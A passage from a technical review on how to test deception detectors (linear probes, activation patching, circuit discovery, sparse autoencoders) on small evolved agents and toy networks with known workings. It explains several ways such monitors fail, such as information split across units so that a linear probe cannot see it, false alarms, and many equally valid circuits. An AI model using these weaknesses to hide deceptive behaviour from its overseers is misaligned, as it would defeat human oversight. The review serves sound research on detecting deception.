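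This measure would be useful for studying deception if *E* were something about the receiver, such as whether it followed the last signal. If *R* is 0 for all the internal units together, the sender retains nothing about the receiver beyond what it currently senses. A positive value would show only that the information is present, and an experimenter would still have to change that information and see whether the signal changes.

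### Recurrent networks with continuous activity

A table of states becomes impractical when units can take any value in a range, as they do in most neural networks. In a continuous-time recurrent network, a type common in research on evolved agents, each unit's state *yᵢ* changes according to

*τᵢ* d*yᵢ*/d*t* = −*yᵢ* + Σ *wⱼᵢ* σ(*yⱼ* + *θⱼ*) + *Iᵢ*

The unit's state drifts back towards zero at a speed set by *τᵢ*, while the other units push it up or down through the weights *wⱼᵢ* and the sensors through *Iᵢ*. σ is an S-shaped curve and *θⱼ* is a bias. Anyone can write these equations down for an evolved agent, but reading them does not show what the agent will do.

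Researchers therefore borrow methods from the study of physical systems. If the sensor input stays fixed, the activity usually settles into a steady pattern or a repeating cycle, called an attractor. An analyst can find the attractors for each input, then trace how the activity moves between them as the input changes. *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception* (Beer, 2003) applies dynamical analysis to an agent that evolved to catch circles and avoid diamonds. Marstaller and colleagues note that this agent could do without the memory that their own agents needed, because once its activity has entered the attractor for one category, its movement can follow directly from that attractor.

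Beer left open whether the agent contains a "circle detector" or uses representations at all. Clark's commentary, *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, calls the analysis a "tour de force" and a concrete sample of the understanding that this approach can realistically offer. That kind of understanding may be enough for a signalling agent. An analyst might find one attractor with the lamp on and another with it off, and work out which events move the agent between them, without deciding what any single unit stands for.

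With larger trained agents, researchers have to rely more on statistics. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) used reinforcement learning to train agents with memory in ForageWorld, a simulated grid of 96 × 96 squares. The agents had to find food and water and avoid predators. Food grew in patches that ran out and slowly refilled, and after each death the agent started again in a new arena. They also trained the network to track the agent's position relative to its starting point.

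The researchers divided the agents' paths into segments and found that the agents explored new arenas in loops and later travelled mostly between known patches. They used a statistical model of the agents' choices to show that the agents preferred patches they had visited recently or that had yielded more food. The researchers also trained a decoder, which works much like a probe, to predict an agent's future position from its network activity. Its predictions were highly accurate at least 50 to 100 steps ahead.

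Simmons-Edler and colleagues consider the decoder's success a strong sign of planning, and they rightly say that planning is very hard to identify from behaviour alone. But there is a simpler possible explanation. An agent that moves in regular loops, or heads steadily for a known patch, has a fairly predictable future, and its network already represents its current position because the training required it to. A decoder could combine that position with the direction of travel to predict where the agent will go. To rule this out, the researchers could compare their decoder with one that is given only the agent's recent path, or alter the supposed plan inside the network and check whether the agent goes somewhere else. A claim that a sender is planning to mislead a receiver would need the same checks.

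### Many explanations for one network

People who know all the weights of a small network can still explain its behavior differently, even though researchers sometimes call such networks "fully interpretable". The robot with the food weight of −0.8 is an example. Suppose its +0.3 consists of +0.2 from the red glow and +0.1 from other robots' blue lights. Long after the robot has left the food, its lamp is on. The lamp stays on if we remove only the red inputs or only the blue ones, so either set is enough to explain the light and neither is necessary.

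The lamp comes on at the 20th step after the robot leaves the food. Without the blue inputs it would come on at the 28th step, and without the red inputs at the 41st. Which inputs seem to matter therefore depends on whether the experimenter checks if the lamp comes on or measures when it does.

Hidden units make the problem much worse. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute XOR with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units and one output. It has 18 connections, fewer than a Lausanne robot has, so they could search exhaustively for explanations of it. They used both main strategies in this kind of research.

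One strategy is to look for a circuit first and interpret it afterwards. Méloux and colleagues deleted every possible combination of parts and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly by themselves. For each circuit, they then listed the logic-gate descriptions of its units that agreed with the units' activations. They found an average of about 536 descriptions per circuit, or more than 45,000 in all.

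The other strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. The researchers matched the algorithm's intermediate steps to groups of units, then replaced those units' values with values from another input. A match was perfect if every replacement had the effect the algorithm predicted. They tried two algorithms and found perfect matches for both, 159 in total.

The choice of algorithm matters for deception. Imagine a sender that lights up if there is food nearby or a rival nearby, but not both. Both of these formulas describe it exactly:

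- (food **or** rival) **and not** (food **and** rival)
- (food **and not** rival) **or** (rival **and not** food)

Only the second formula includes the step "rival and not food", which is true exactly when the light might lure a rival to an empty place. So if both formulas match the sender's network perfectly, nobody can tell from the network whether a probe has found "the deceptive step".

Slightly larger networks had far more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first one. None of the networks had only one explanation with the circuit-first strategy, and fewer than 2% did with the algorithm-first one. Keeping only the simplest explanations still left more than one. Training a network on several logic functions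 at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four functions.

*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a 2026 follow-up, reports that larger hidden layers produce a greater number of equivalent circuits, while methods that encourage sparse networks are only weakly linked to having a unique circuit. Keeping the hidden layer small therefore seems more likely to yield a unique circuit than training a larger network to be sparse.

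Networks trained separately on the same task can also differ in how many units carry the answer. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. All were 100% accurate. The researchers then looked for the smallest group of units in each network that carried the running answer. A group met this standard if copying its activity from another sequence changed the output to match that sequence at least 90% of the time. The smallest group had two units in ten of the networks, three in 19 and four in one.

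He and colleagues also show that a claim like "the circuit has three units" combines two claims that require very different amounts of evidence. One example proves that some group of three works, but proving that no smaller group works requires ruling out every one. In a large language model, this can take hundreds of thousands of interventions, and the result is still statistical because nobody can test every prompt. If a network has five hidden units and a short list of possible inputs, an experimenter can test all 32 groups on every input and be certain.

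#### Whether rival explanations are really different

The same problem exists in language models. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons in three small models on two-step questions, such as naming the villain in the story of a certain film's hero. Overwriting all 12 neurons changed the answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, overwriting either of two subsets with no shared neurons was enough to change it. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes two perfectly accurate circuits for the same task that overlap by only 4.1%.

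But circuits that look different may do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 sequence-copying circuits from five language models, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits differed in structure, but a circuit found with one set of words generally worked on the others too. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most of the circuits shared were enough for at least 99% of their performance. They conclude that the search method picks one of many interchangeable circuits each time. As a check, they trained small networks that did use two mechanisms, and their tests detected the difference. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports rival circuits that were not interchangeable, so experimenters have to test whether circuits are interchangeable in each case.

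Méloux and colleagues discuss the more practical reply that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. Physicists accept something similar in classical mechanics, where two formulations describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. This reply works well if an experimenter wants to know which change will stop a sender from misleading others, because any explanation that predicts the change correctly will do. It works poorly if the experimenter wants to score a detector by whether it found a particular unit, because another equally good explanation may give that unit a different role or leave it out.

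#### What is certain under every explanation

An experimenter can avoid this dispute by relying on facts that every correct explanation must fit. The table is for a network small enough to test exhaustively.

| Question about the sender | Does the network settle it? |
|---|---|
| What will it do with these readings and this internal state? | Yes |
| What happens if this gate or connection is removed? | Yes |
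| What happens if this unit is silenced? | Yes, for a stated replacement value |
| Can the signal depend on the receiver? | Yes, once the experimenter knows what the sensors can register |
| Which units form the circuit? | Often not, because several sets may work |
| Which algorithm does it use? | Often not, because several may match |
| Why did it evolve? | No; this takes ancestors and control lineages |

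For the robot with the food weight of −0.8, each of the first four questions has a definite answer. For example, without its food input, the robot would also be lit at the food. An experimenter can test a detector against facts like these without first deciding which part of the robot to call deceptive.

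## Earlier tests of analysis methods on networks whose workings were known

Researchers have tested several network analysis methods on systems whose workings they already knew, but none of these tests involved deception. The methods are meant to find which units influence which others, or which parts of a network a behaviour depends on. Some widely used methods produced wrong results even on networks of ten or twenty units.

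### Recovering the connections of evolved networks

The closest precedent is the study in which Tehrani-Saleh and Adami evolved Markov Brains, the small networks of logic gates, and tried to recover their connections from recordings of their activity. They used transfer entropy, a measure popular in neuroscience, where researchers can record neurons without knowing which ones influence each other. The transfer entropy from unit *X* to unit *Y* is the amount by which knowing *X* reduces the uncertainty about *Y*'s next state, beyond what *Y*'s own present state already reveals:

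*TE*(*X*→*Y*) = *H*(*Y*ₜ₊₁ | *Y*ₜ) − *H*(*Y*ₜ₊₁ | *Y*ₜ, *X*ₜ)

*H* is Shannon entropy in bits. If *X* adds no information about *Y*, the two terms are equal and the transfer entropy is 0.

Transfer entropy fails to detect the influence of either input to an XOR gate. Suppose the gate turns unit *Z* on when exactly one of *X* and *Y* is on, and *X* and *Y* behave like two fair coins. If *X* is on, *Z* comes on only when *Y* is off, and if *X* is off, *Z* comes on only when *Y* is on. Each happens half the time, so knowing *X* alone leaves *Z* as uncertain as before, and the same is true of *Y*. Both transfer entropies are therefore 0, although *X* and *Y* together determine *Z*.

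With an AND gate, the error is smaller. *Z* is on a quarter of the time, so its entropy is 0.81 bits. If *X* is off, *Z* is off, and if *X* is on, *Z* is equally likely to be on or off, which leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty on average. Transfer entropy therefore attributes 0.31 bits to each input, leaving 0.19 of the 0.81 bits unexplained. Of the 16 possible gates with two inputs, eight produce the same error as AND and two the same error as XOR. The other six depend on one input or none, and transfer entropy handles them correctly.

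How well the measure works therefore depends on which gates a network contains. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami evolved 100 populations for each of two tasks, over 10,000 generations. In the motion-detection task, 98 populations produced a perfect network. The second task was sound localisation, in which two sensors act as ears and the network has to use the delay between them to work out which of five directions a sound came from. For this task, 71 populations produced a perfect network.

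The researchers then recorded every unit of each perfect network in every possible trial, and took any transfer entropy above 0 to mean that one unit influenced another. They compared these inferred influences with the links they had worked out from the gates.

| Average per network | Motion detection | Sound localisation |
|---|---|---|
| **Real links found** | 6.8 (73.1% of real links) | 10.1 (78.7%) |
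| **False alarms** | 19.0 (7.7% of unlinked pairs) | 45.1 (18.5%) |
| **Share of claimed links that were real** | About 26% | About 18% |

False alarms outnumbered hits because real links were rare. A network of 16 units has 256 possible links, counting those from a unit to itself. Going by the percentages, an average motion detector had only about nine real links and 247 unlinked pairs, so a 7.7% false alarm rate produced about 19 false alarms, while a 73.1% hit rate produced about seven hits. A deception detector would have the same problem if it monitored a system that is nearly always honest. The detector's AUROC would not reveal this, because AUROC does not depend on how common deception is.

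Many of the false alarms came from accidental correlations. A signal with a regular rhythm can make information seem to flow backwards, from a unit to the one that drives it. Longer recordings would not have helped, because the networks had no randomness and would only have repeated the same activity. Using more of each unit's past would have reduced the false alarms but missed more real links. The conditions were unusually good, since the researchers had noise-free recordings of every unit, which neuroscientists never have.

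### Information that no single unit holds

XOR is more than a minor problem because some evolved networks use it to store information. In *Information Fragmentation, Encryption and Information Flow in Complex Biological Networks*, Bohm, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2022) evolved Markov Brains on a memory task. Each network received one bit at a time, and its five outputs had to show the bits from one, three, five, seven and eight steps earlier. After 40,000 generations, 100 of 250 populations had a network that did the task perfectly.

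Some of these networks simply passed each bit from unit to unit. Another XORed a bit *x* with the next bit *k*, stored the result in one unit and *k* in another, and then XORed the two units. The second XOR recovers *x*, because (*x* XOR *k*) XOR *k* = *x*. Until then, neither unit alone carries any information about *x*. Cryptographers use the same method in the one-time pad, with *k* as the key. Bohm and colleagues found that this roundabout way of delaying a bit by one step was not rare.

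To find such hidden information, they checked every combination of units. They define the fragmentation of a feature *Y* as the size of the smallest set of units *S* for which

*I*(*S*; *Y*) ≥ *θH*(*Y*)

where *I* is the information that the set holds about the feature and *θ* is the fraction of the feature's entropy that the set has to account for. With *θ* = 1, the set must predict the feature perfectly. The encrypted bit has a fragmentation of 2, and one network had an output with a fragmentation of 3.

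Fragmentation matters for deception detectors because many of them are linear probes. If *x* and *k* are independent fair bits, any weighted sum of the two units ranks exactly half of the pairs correctly, so a linear probe on them has an AUROC of 0.5. A probe with a hidden layer could recover the bit, so a linear probe's failure does not show that a network lacks the information.

The method of Bohm and colleagues also has limits. The number of combinations of units doubles with each added unit, reaching 8,192 for 13 units. A set of units can also predict something without causing it. In one network that evolved to catch or avoid falling blocks, two different sets predicted the same unit perfectly, and it was unclear even from the wiring which set was responsible.

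Near the end of a block's fall, some of the block-catching networks that played perfectly no longer held full information about the block's size or direction. Bohm and colleagues suggest that these networks had already reached a decision and no longer stored the information behind it, or that the agent's position relative to the block served as its memory. If a signalling agent works similarly, a detector that reads its activations only while the lamp is on could miss what led to the signal.

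### Removing several parts at once

In lesion studies, researchers intervene in a network instead of only recording it; "lesion" is the neuroscientists' term for a knockout. In *Who Does What?*, Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin tested three ways of measuring how much each unit contributes to performance. They built a ten-unit network by hand and deliberately included features that would mislead an analyst, such as units that back each other up.

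Two common methods failed. Correlating each unit's activity with performance gave a lot of credit to a unit that had no effect on performance at all. Removing one unit at a time missed three units because others could take over their work. The researchers' own algorithm gives every unit a contribution *cᵢ* and predicts performance after any combination of lesions as

performance = *f*(sum of *cᵢ* over the intact units)

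where *f* is a curve that never falls as the sum rises. They fitted the contributions and the curve to 64 of the 1,024 possible combinations. The algorithm identified every unit that mattered, and its predictions for a test set of 230 combinations had a correlation of 0.998 with the actual results.

They then applied the algorithm to three controllers that had evolved to forage and navigate. Its predictions were again nearly perfect, with correlations above 0.99. It also assigned a high contribution to a "command neuron" that switched each agent between two kinds of behaviour, as their earlier analysis had suggested. But nobody had designed these networks, so this agreement is weaker evidence than the result on the hand-built one. *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis* also reports that, in evolved agents, a method using multiple lesions predicted the effects of such lesions significantly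 better than one using single lesions.

Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004), in *Fair attribution of functional contribution in artificial and biological networks*, based a lesion method on the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a group's earnings fairly among its members. *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* explains how this applies to networks. The parts of the network are the players, and the worth *v*(*S*) of a group *S* is the network's performance when only that group is intact. The Shapley value of part *i* is the average of

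*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)

over all the orders in which one could add the parts, where *S* is the group already in place when *i* joins. Suppose a signal needs either of two identical gates, so that single lesions give both a contribution of 0. In the Shapley calculation, whichever gate comes first adds the whole signal and the other adds nothing, so each gets one half.

The number of orders grows extremely fast with network size, so researchers have to estimate the Shapley value for larger networks. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues, 2006) does this for evolved foraging controllers with up to 100 elements.

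In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) found a case where single lesions mislead. They evolved a network of 19 units to play the arcade game Space Invaders, and it averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play. Removing the output unit for "no action" made little difference, but removing only that unit's connection to itself did more damage than any other single lesion.

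This happened because another unit kept pushing the "no action" unit up, while that unit's connection to itself held it down. Without the self-connection, the agent chose "no action" too often and stopped playing. Removing the whole "no action" unit did no harm because the agent could no longer choose it. Cutting both the self-connection and the input that pushed the unit up also restored the score. The Shapley method ranked the "no action" unit as the most important in the network and gave its harmful input a negative value, though single lesions had suggested that neither mattered much.

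A Shapley value is one definition of "contribution", so it can't be wrong in the way a predicted connection can. Fakhar and Hilgetag also point out that it does not show what a part computes. As with single knockouts, an experimenter studying a signalling agent would do better to measure its signals than its overall score. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025), Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues later applied the method to Mixtral, a language model with tens of billions of weights. There is no complete explanation of Mixtral to compare their results with.

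### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

Some methods find real patterns without explaining how a system works. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) demonstrated this on the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I computer. Engineers understand the chip completely, and an exact simulation records the state of all 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording treated the chip like a brain with three behaviours: starting the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

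"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" tested neuroscience methods on a simulated chip running three video games. Removing one transistor at a time changed nothing in 1,565 cases and stopped every game from starting in 1,560. The remaining transistors mattered only for some of the games. They carry out simple operations, such as part of an addition, that those games happened to need while starting, but someone who did not know the chip might conclude that it had a "Donkey Kong transistor".

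Recordings were also misleading. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although none of them was directly involved in setting it. A probe for brightness would probably have done well on these transistors. Granger causality, a relative of transfer entropy, correctly showed that the chip's registers, which hold numbers, affect its accumulator, which collects results. But it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers during Pitfall, and for Donkey Kong it linked two parts of the decoder that work independently. Another method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, some of which matched the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory, but finding these signals doesn't explain how the chip processes information.

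Jonas and Kording set a high standard because they wanted the kind of understanding an engineering student has. They also recorded only the start of each game, and they concede that the lesions would have been more informative with tasks that isolate a single operation. Fakhar and Hilgetag take the result as a reason to remove several parts at once. That would help when parts can back each other up, but a list of each part's contribution still would not show that a group of transistors adds numbers.

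Jonas and Kording say people should be careful about generalising from a chip to a brain, but they see little reason to expect these methods to work better on brains, which are larger and noisier. They recommend trying new methods on processors first.

### Transformers with built-in answers

Language models are transformers, so researchers also wanted transformers whose workings they knew. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that calculates the weights a transformer needs to implement a given short program, so the network requires no training.

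A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, and MLP layers, which process each position separately. Every layer reads from and writes to the residual stream, a shared list of numbers at each position. Tracr's programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to these layers.

One example program calculates what share of the letters so far are "x". For "xacx", it outputs 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Tracr compiles it in six steps.

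1. It draws a graph of the program's operations. Here, one marks each "x" with a 1 and every other letter with a 0, and the next averages these marks.
2. It works out which values each operation can produce.
3. It translates each operation into a piece of network. The marking becomes an MLP and the averaging becomes attention.
4. It assigns the pieces to layers, so that each result is ready before another piece needs it.
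5. It gives every result its own place in the residual stream. This model has 14 places, 12 for the input and one for each of the two results.
6. It converts the whole design into weights.

Someone testing an analysis method on this model can look up exactly where it stores the marks. But compiled models differ greatly from trained ones. Most of a compiled model's weights are zero, and each result is stored in its own location, whereas trained models often pack several features into the same units. A method could do well on a compiled model just by ignoring everything that is zero.

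*InterpBench* addresses this by training new transformers to follow the compiled ones. Of its 86 models, 85 are based on Tracr programs, and the last follows a simplified version of a circuit that researchers had found by hand in GPT-2, an early language model. That circuit helps GPT-2 complete sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

To train the new network, the researchers first assign each part of the program to a part of the network. They then run the network on one input, but replace the activations of an assigned part with those it has on another input, and make the corresponding replacement in the program. Training penalises the network whenever its output differs from the program's.

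These swaps alone are not enough, because they never disturb the unassigned parts. Imagine a program that computes 3*x* + 2, and a network in which one assigned unit does so correctly. Two unassigned units could add *x* and subtract *x*. Their effects cancel, so the network passes every test, yet changing only one of them would change the answer. InterpBench therefore also swaps the activations of unassigned parts and penalises any change in the output. The full training loss is

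*L* = *L*(correct output) + *L*(assigned parts) + *w* *L*(unassigned parts)

with *w* between 0.4 and 10 for the 16 main models. The makers trained each of these until it passed all the swap tests on the validation data. In models trained without the last term, parts outside the intended circuit often did affect the output.

Even the stricter models may not follow their circuits perfectly. Some outputs changed when the makers set the activations of unassigned parts to zero instead of swapping them. The training allows those parts to contribute a constant, which zeroing removes. The makers accept that the circuits may not be "entirely true", but note that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

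#### Which circuit-finding methods did well

InterpBench tested five methods on its 16 main models. Each method had to separate the connections in the circuit from those outside it, and the score was the AUROC.

| Method | How it judges connections or units | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **ACDC** | Replaces the signal on each connection and checks the effect | Best overall, though not on every model |
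| **Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients** | Estimates the effect from gradients at several points between two inputs | Not significantly different from ACDC |
| **Subnetwork probing on connections** | Learns which connections to keep | Close behind; significantly worse than ACDC |
| **Subnetwork probing on units** | Learns which units to keep | Clearly worse than ACDC (*p* ≈ 0.0004) |
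| **Plain edge attribution patching** | Estimates the effect from gradients at a single point | Poor |

A gradient measures how much the output would change after a tiny change inside the network. Gradients in these models were very small, possibly because the makers had trained the models until they passed every test. This could explain why some gradient-based methods did badly, and those methods might still work well on an ordinary transformer.

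In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) used InterpBench to both train and test a circuit finder. They added eight models and trained the finder, itself a network, on the wiring, activations and correct circuits of 25 cases. On 16 cases it had not seen, its median AUROC was 0.946. A version that could not pass information between related connections still reached 0.926. Another method, fitted to each model separately without the correct circuits, reached 0.950.

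The training and test cases came from the same construction process, so the circuit finder may have learned what InterpBench circuits look like rather than what circuits in general look like. Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to models of this kind.

### Every subcircuit of a tiny network

In a 2026 exercise, researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of two units each to compute XOR. They then listed every subcircuit they could make by deleting units and connections, so they didn't need a search method. Several subcircuits gave the right answer on all four inputs, which repeats the finding of Méloux and colleagues that one network can have many perfect circuits. The new question was whether stricter tests of the outputs could single one out.

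The researchers compared the subcircuits' raw outputs with the full network's instead of just checking whether each answer was 0 or 1. They also added noise to the inputs and tried inputs far outside the normal range, such as 0 and 10 instead of 0 and 1. The two best subcircuits were still too similar to tell apart.

The researchers had added noise to the inputs during training, so they also trained a network without it. The subcircuits of this network differed more, but which one was better depended on the test. One handled noise better, and another did better on distant inputs. Some subcircuits beat the full network on noisy inputs, which is odd for something meant to explain that network. The researchers concluded that the right subcircuit cannot be identified from outputs alone and that the next step is to intervene inside the network.

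This is a toy example, and its makers treat their conclusions as suggestive. But they had every subcircuit and knew exactly what the network was supposed to compute. Researchers who find one circuit that reproduces a large model's outputs have much less reason to think it is the only one.

### Whether the results carry over to ordinary networks

In these tests, methods that changed a network usually gave better results than methods that only observed it, and changing several parts together worked better than changing one at a time. Transfer entropy, correlations with performance, and transistor activity that tracked pixels all suggested roles that the parts did not have. Probes also only read activations, so they call for the same caution. Interventions could also mislead, as the "Donkey Kong transistor" shows.

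It is much less clear whether a method that succeeds on networks with built-in answers will succeed on ordinary ones. InterpBench offers some evidence that it might. The paper reports running ACDC on its own models, on Tracr's and on transformers trained normally for the same tasks, then removing whatever ACDC rejected. After these removals, the InterpBench models' accuracy was closer to that of the normal models than Tracr's was. Their weights were also distributed more like those of a normal transformer. But the accuracy result shows only that ACDC's choices affected the InterpBench and normal models similarly. It can't show that ACDC found the right circuits in the normal models, because nobody knows what those circuits are.

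Rankings of methods have also sometimes differed between tests. In an earlier comparison, which relied mostly on circuits found by hand, subnetwork probing performed about as well as ACDC, but on InterpBench ACDC did clearly better. The hand-found circuits may have been incomplete, or the small gradients in InterpBench may have put subnetwork probing at a disadvantage. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that, on the GPT-2 sentence task, different methods find different parts of the known circuit and none finds all of it. They also cite concerns that results on synthetic models may not transfer to naturally trained ones.

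InterpBench argues that its benchmark is useful even if success on it does not transfer. The benchmark's models are small and each does only one task, so a method that fails on them should not be trusted on a large language model. This rule is sensible for most methods, but the gradient problem shows that it can have exceptions.

In an online discussion, one of the makers suggested that researchers could keep improving such models until they were realistic enough to settle whether a method works. A critic agreed that known answers were valuable, but argued that researchers can't be sure which algorithm a model learned if they train it realistically, and that forcing it to learn a particular algorithm may make it unrealistic. The critic concluded that researchers should not simply try to raise their scores on InterpBench, as they might on a test of what models can do.

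Small evolved agents partly resolve this dilemma. Nobody chooses their algorithm in advance, but an experimenter can check a method's predictions by removing parts of an agent and seeing what happens.

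## Running a deception detector on small agents and scoring it

A deception detector is narrower in purpose than most of the methods in those earlier tests. It takes an agent's activity at a given moment and returns a score for how likely the agent is to be deceiving someone. To test a detector on small agents, an experimenter first has to find agents with activity it can read, and the Lausanne robots have very little.

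### What each detector needs

Linear probes are the most common choice. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set the pattern in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), and Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe the recipe. The researchers take a simple statement, such as one about the blue whale, and insert it as a language model's reply twice. One copy follows an instruction to play an honest person and the other an instruction to play a deceptive one. They record the activations *a* at one layer for each token (a word or part of a word) of the reply. They then fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

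*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*a* + *b*))

is close to 1 under the deceptive instruction and close to 0 under the honest one. They leave out the last five tokens, where the reply would reveal whether the statement is true. The probe therefore has to rely on how the instruction changed the model's state. To score a new reply, they average over its tokens. The choice of instructions matters most. Among 2,000 such probes, it explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of layer explained 2.7%.

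For an agent without language, the nearest equivalent contrast is a set of paired moments when the agent sends the same signal, once deceptively and once honestly, with the signal's output unit hidden from the probe. In a Lausanne robot, however, the sensors connect directly to the outputs, so the probe would have only the sensor readings. Someone could fit the same probe from a log of those readings without looking inside the robot.

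Agents that store their strategy in a table are even less useful as test cases. Smith and colleagues imagine a model that is just a huge list of stored replies, some of them deceptive. Nothing connects one deceptive entry with another, so a classifier trained on some of them cannot identify the rest. The Q-learning agents in the Sir Philip Sidney game and the CFR poker player use tables of this kind.

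Activation patching can show whether a probe has found something the network uses. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines it as overwriting some activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" in the source run and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" in the target run. A third run repeats the target but copies in one activation from the source. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation was enough to change it, and if nothing changes, the relevant information was elsewhere. With a signalling agent, the source could be an honest moment and the target a deceptive one.

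*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that patching results can depend on how researchers choose the inputs and measure the effect. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) lists checks for this, including recording both unpatched outputs first, making sure the altered input is of a kind the model normally receives, and repeating the experiment with other measures. In a very small network, the experimenter can test every pair of inputs instead of choosing some. The ten-sensor network with five hidden units has 1,024 possible inputs, which form about a million ordered pairs. Patching each hidden unit separately for every pair takes about five million very short runs.

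*Functional Abstraction of Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2025) describes circuit discovery as looking for the sub-network that implements a given behaviour. To turn this method into a detector, an experimenter could find the circuit behind some known deceptive signals and raise an alarm whenever that circuit is active. Circuit discovery needs removable parts and a measurable behaviour, and Markov Brains have both. But a small network can have several circuits that each reproduce the same behaviour perfectly, and alarms based on different circuits may go off for different signals.

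Researchers use sparse autoencoders because single units in a language model often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rebuild the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a long list. Training penalises the use of many directions at once, which researchers hope will make each direction stand for one concept. They can then check whether any direction is active mainly during deception. According to Barez and colleagues, the method had been applied to models with billions of weights by mid-2024. They say its known problems include directions that never become active and directions that change when training starts from different random numbers.

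A sparse autoencoder has little to separate in a network with five hidden units. It would be better suited to the poker-playing DQN, which has layers of 256 units, or to the hidden-role agents of Aitchison and colleagues, but nobody can fully explain those networks. This makes sparse autoencoders the hardest of these methods to test against a known mechanism.

Self-report methods question the system. Cooney and colleagues ask a language model "Did you lie?" and apply a probe to its activations as it answers. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) asks a fixed set of questions unrelated to the suspected lie, on the theory that a model that has just lied will answer them differently. Small signalling agents can't answer questions, but an experimenter could put one through a fixed series of situations after each signal and compare its reactions. This works only if signalling leaves a trace in the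 agent's memory. A Lausanne robot's only memory is a fading record of contact with food and poison, which shows where the robot has been but not whether it misled others.

| Method | What it needs | Small agents that supply it |
|---|---|---|
| **Linear probe** | Labelled activations between sensors and outputs | Evolved or trained networks with hidden units, such as a small Kuhn poker player |
| **Activation patching** | Two comparable runs and internal values to swap | The same networks, and Markov Brains |
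| **Circuit discovery** | Removable parts and a measurable behaviour | Markov Brains and very small networks |
| **Sparse autoencoder** | Many units that each respond to several things | Larger trained agents, which nobody can fully explain |
| **Self-report** | A system that answers questions | None |

### The test, step by step

The experimenter first defines what the detector should find. For an evolved robot, this has to be a functionally deceptive signal, because nobody can show that the robot knows or intends anything. The definition also needs a baseline for the receiver's loss. Mitri calls a signal deceptive if it leaves receivers worse off than if they had not perceived it, and merely unreliable if it leaves them worse off than a random signal would. She classes bluffing about one's own strength as unreliable, so her definition might not count a poker player's bluffs as deceptive.

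The experimenter then labels the signals, puts borderline cases in a separate set, and freezes the labels. It also helps if the person who builds the detector cannot see the labels for the test lineages.

The next step is to train the detector on some lineages and test it on others. Splitting the recorded moments at random would make the test much too easy. The robots act every 50 milliseconds, so almost every moment in the test data would have a near copy in the training data, from the same robot in nearly the same place.

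Testing on new lineages is harder with hidden units, because their roles can differ between lineages. The third hidden unit might respond to food in one lineage and to rivals in another, so a probe fitted to the first would not work in the second. The experimenter can reuse the procedure, including which layer to read, how to fit the probe and where to set the alarm threshold, but has to refit the probe in each test lineage using some of that lineage's labelled signals, then score it on the rest. This is easier than real monitoring, because a system that has never been caught deceiving provides no labelled deception for fitting a probe.

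Refitting a probe can also create differences that are not in the network. *The Truth Was Never Gone* compares refitted and frozen probes on a single language model under 14 versions of an instruction. Probes refitted for each version had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while one frozen probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. The paper recommends reporting both. With evolved agents, the experimenter can move a frozen probe between generations of the same lineage, where inheritance should keep most units in the same roles.

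The detector then has to beat a behavioural baseline, which uses only the agent's movements and signals. If the baseline identifies deceptive signals equally well, examining the network has added nothing. A second baseline should use the sensor readings. In a network without memory, the hidden units depend only on those readings, so they cannot contain information that the readings lack. A linear probe on the hidden units can still outperform a linear classifier on the sensors if the network has combined the readings usefully, for example into "rival and not food". A layer with random weights can also combine its inputs usefully by chance, so the experimenter should run the same probe on a saved first-generation ancestor.

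Finally, the experimenter reports how many deceptive signals the detector missed and how many honest ones it flagged, using a threshold set on the training lineages. The false alarm rate should be reported separately for each kind of honest agent. Suppose a test has 950 honest signals from robots that mark food and 50 from robots that mark poison. A detector that catches every deceptive signal but also flags all 50 poison signals has an overall false alarm rate of 5%. If it gives every flagged signal the same high score and every other signal the same low score, its AUROC is 0.975. Both figures look good even though the detector wrongly flags every honest signal from the robots that mark poison.

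### Comparison groups

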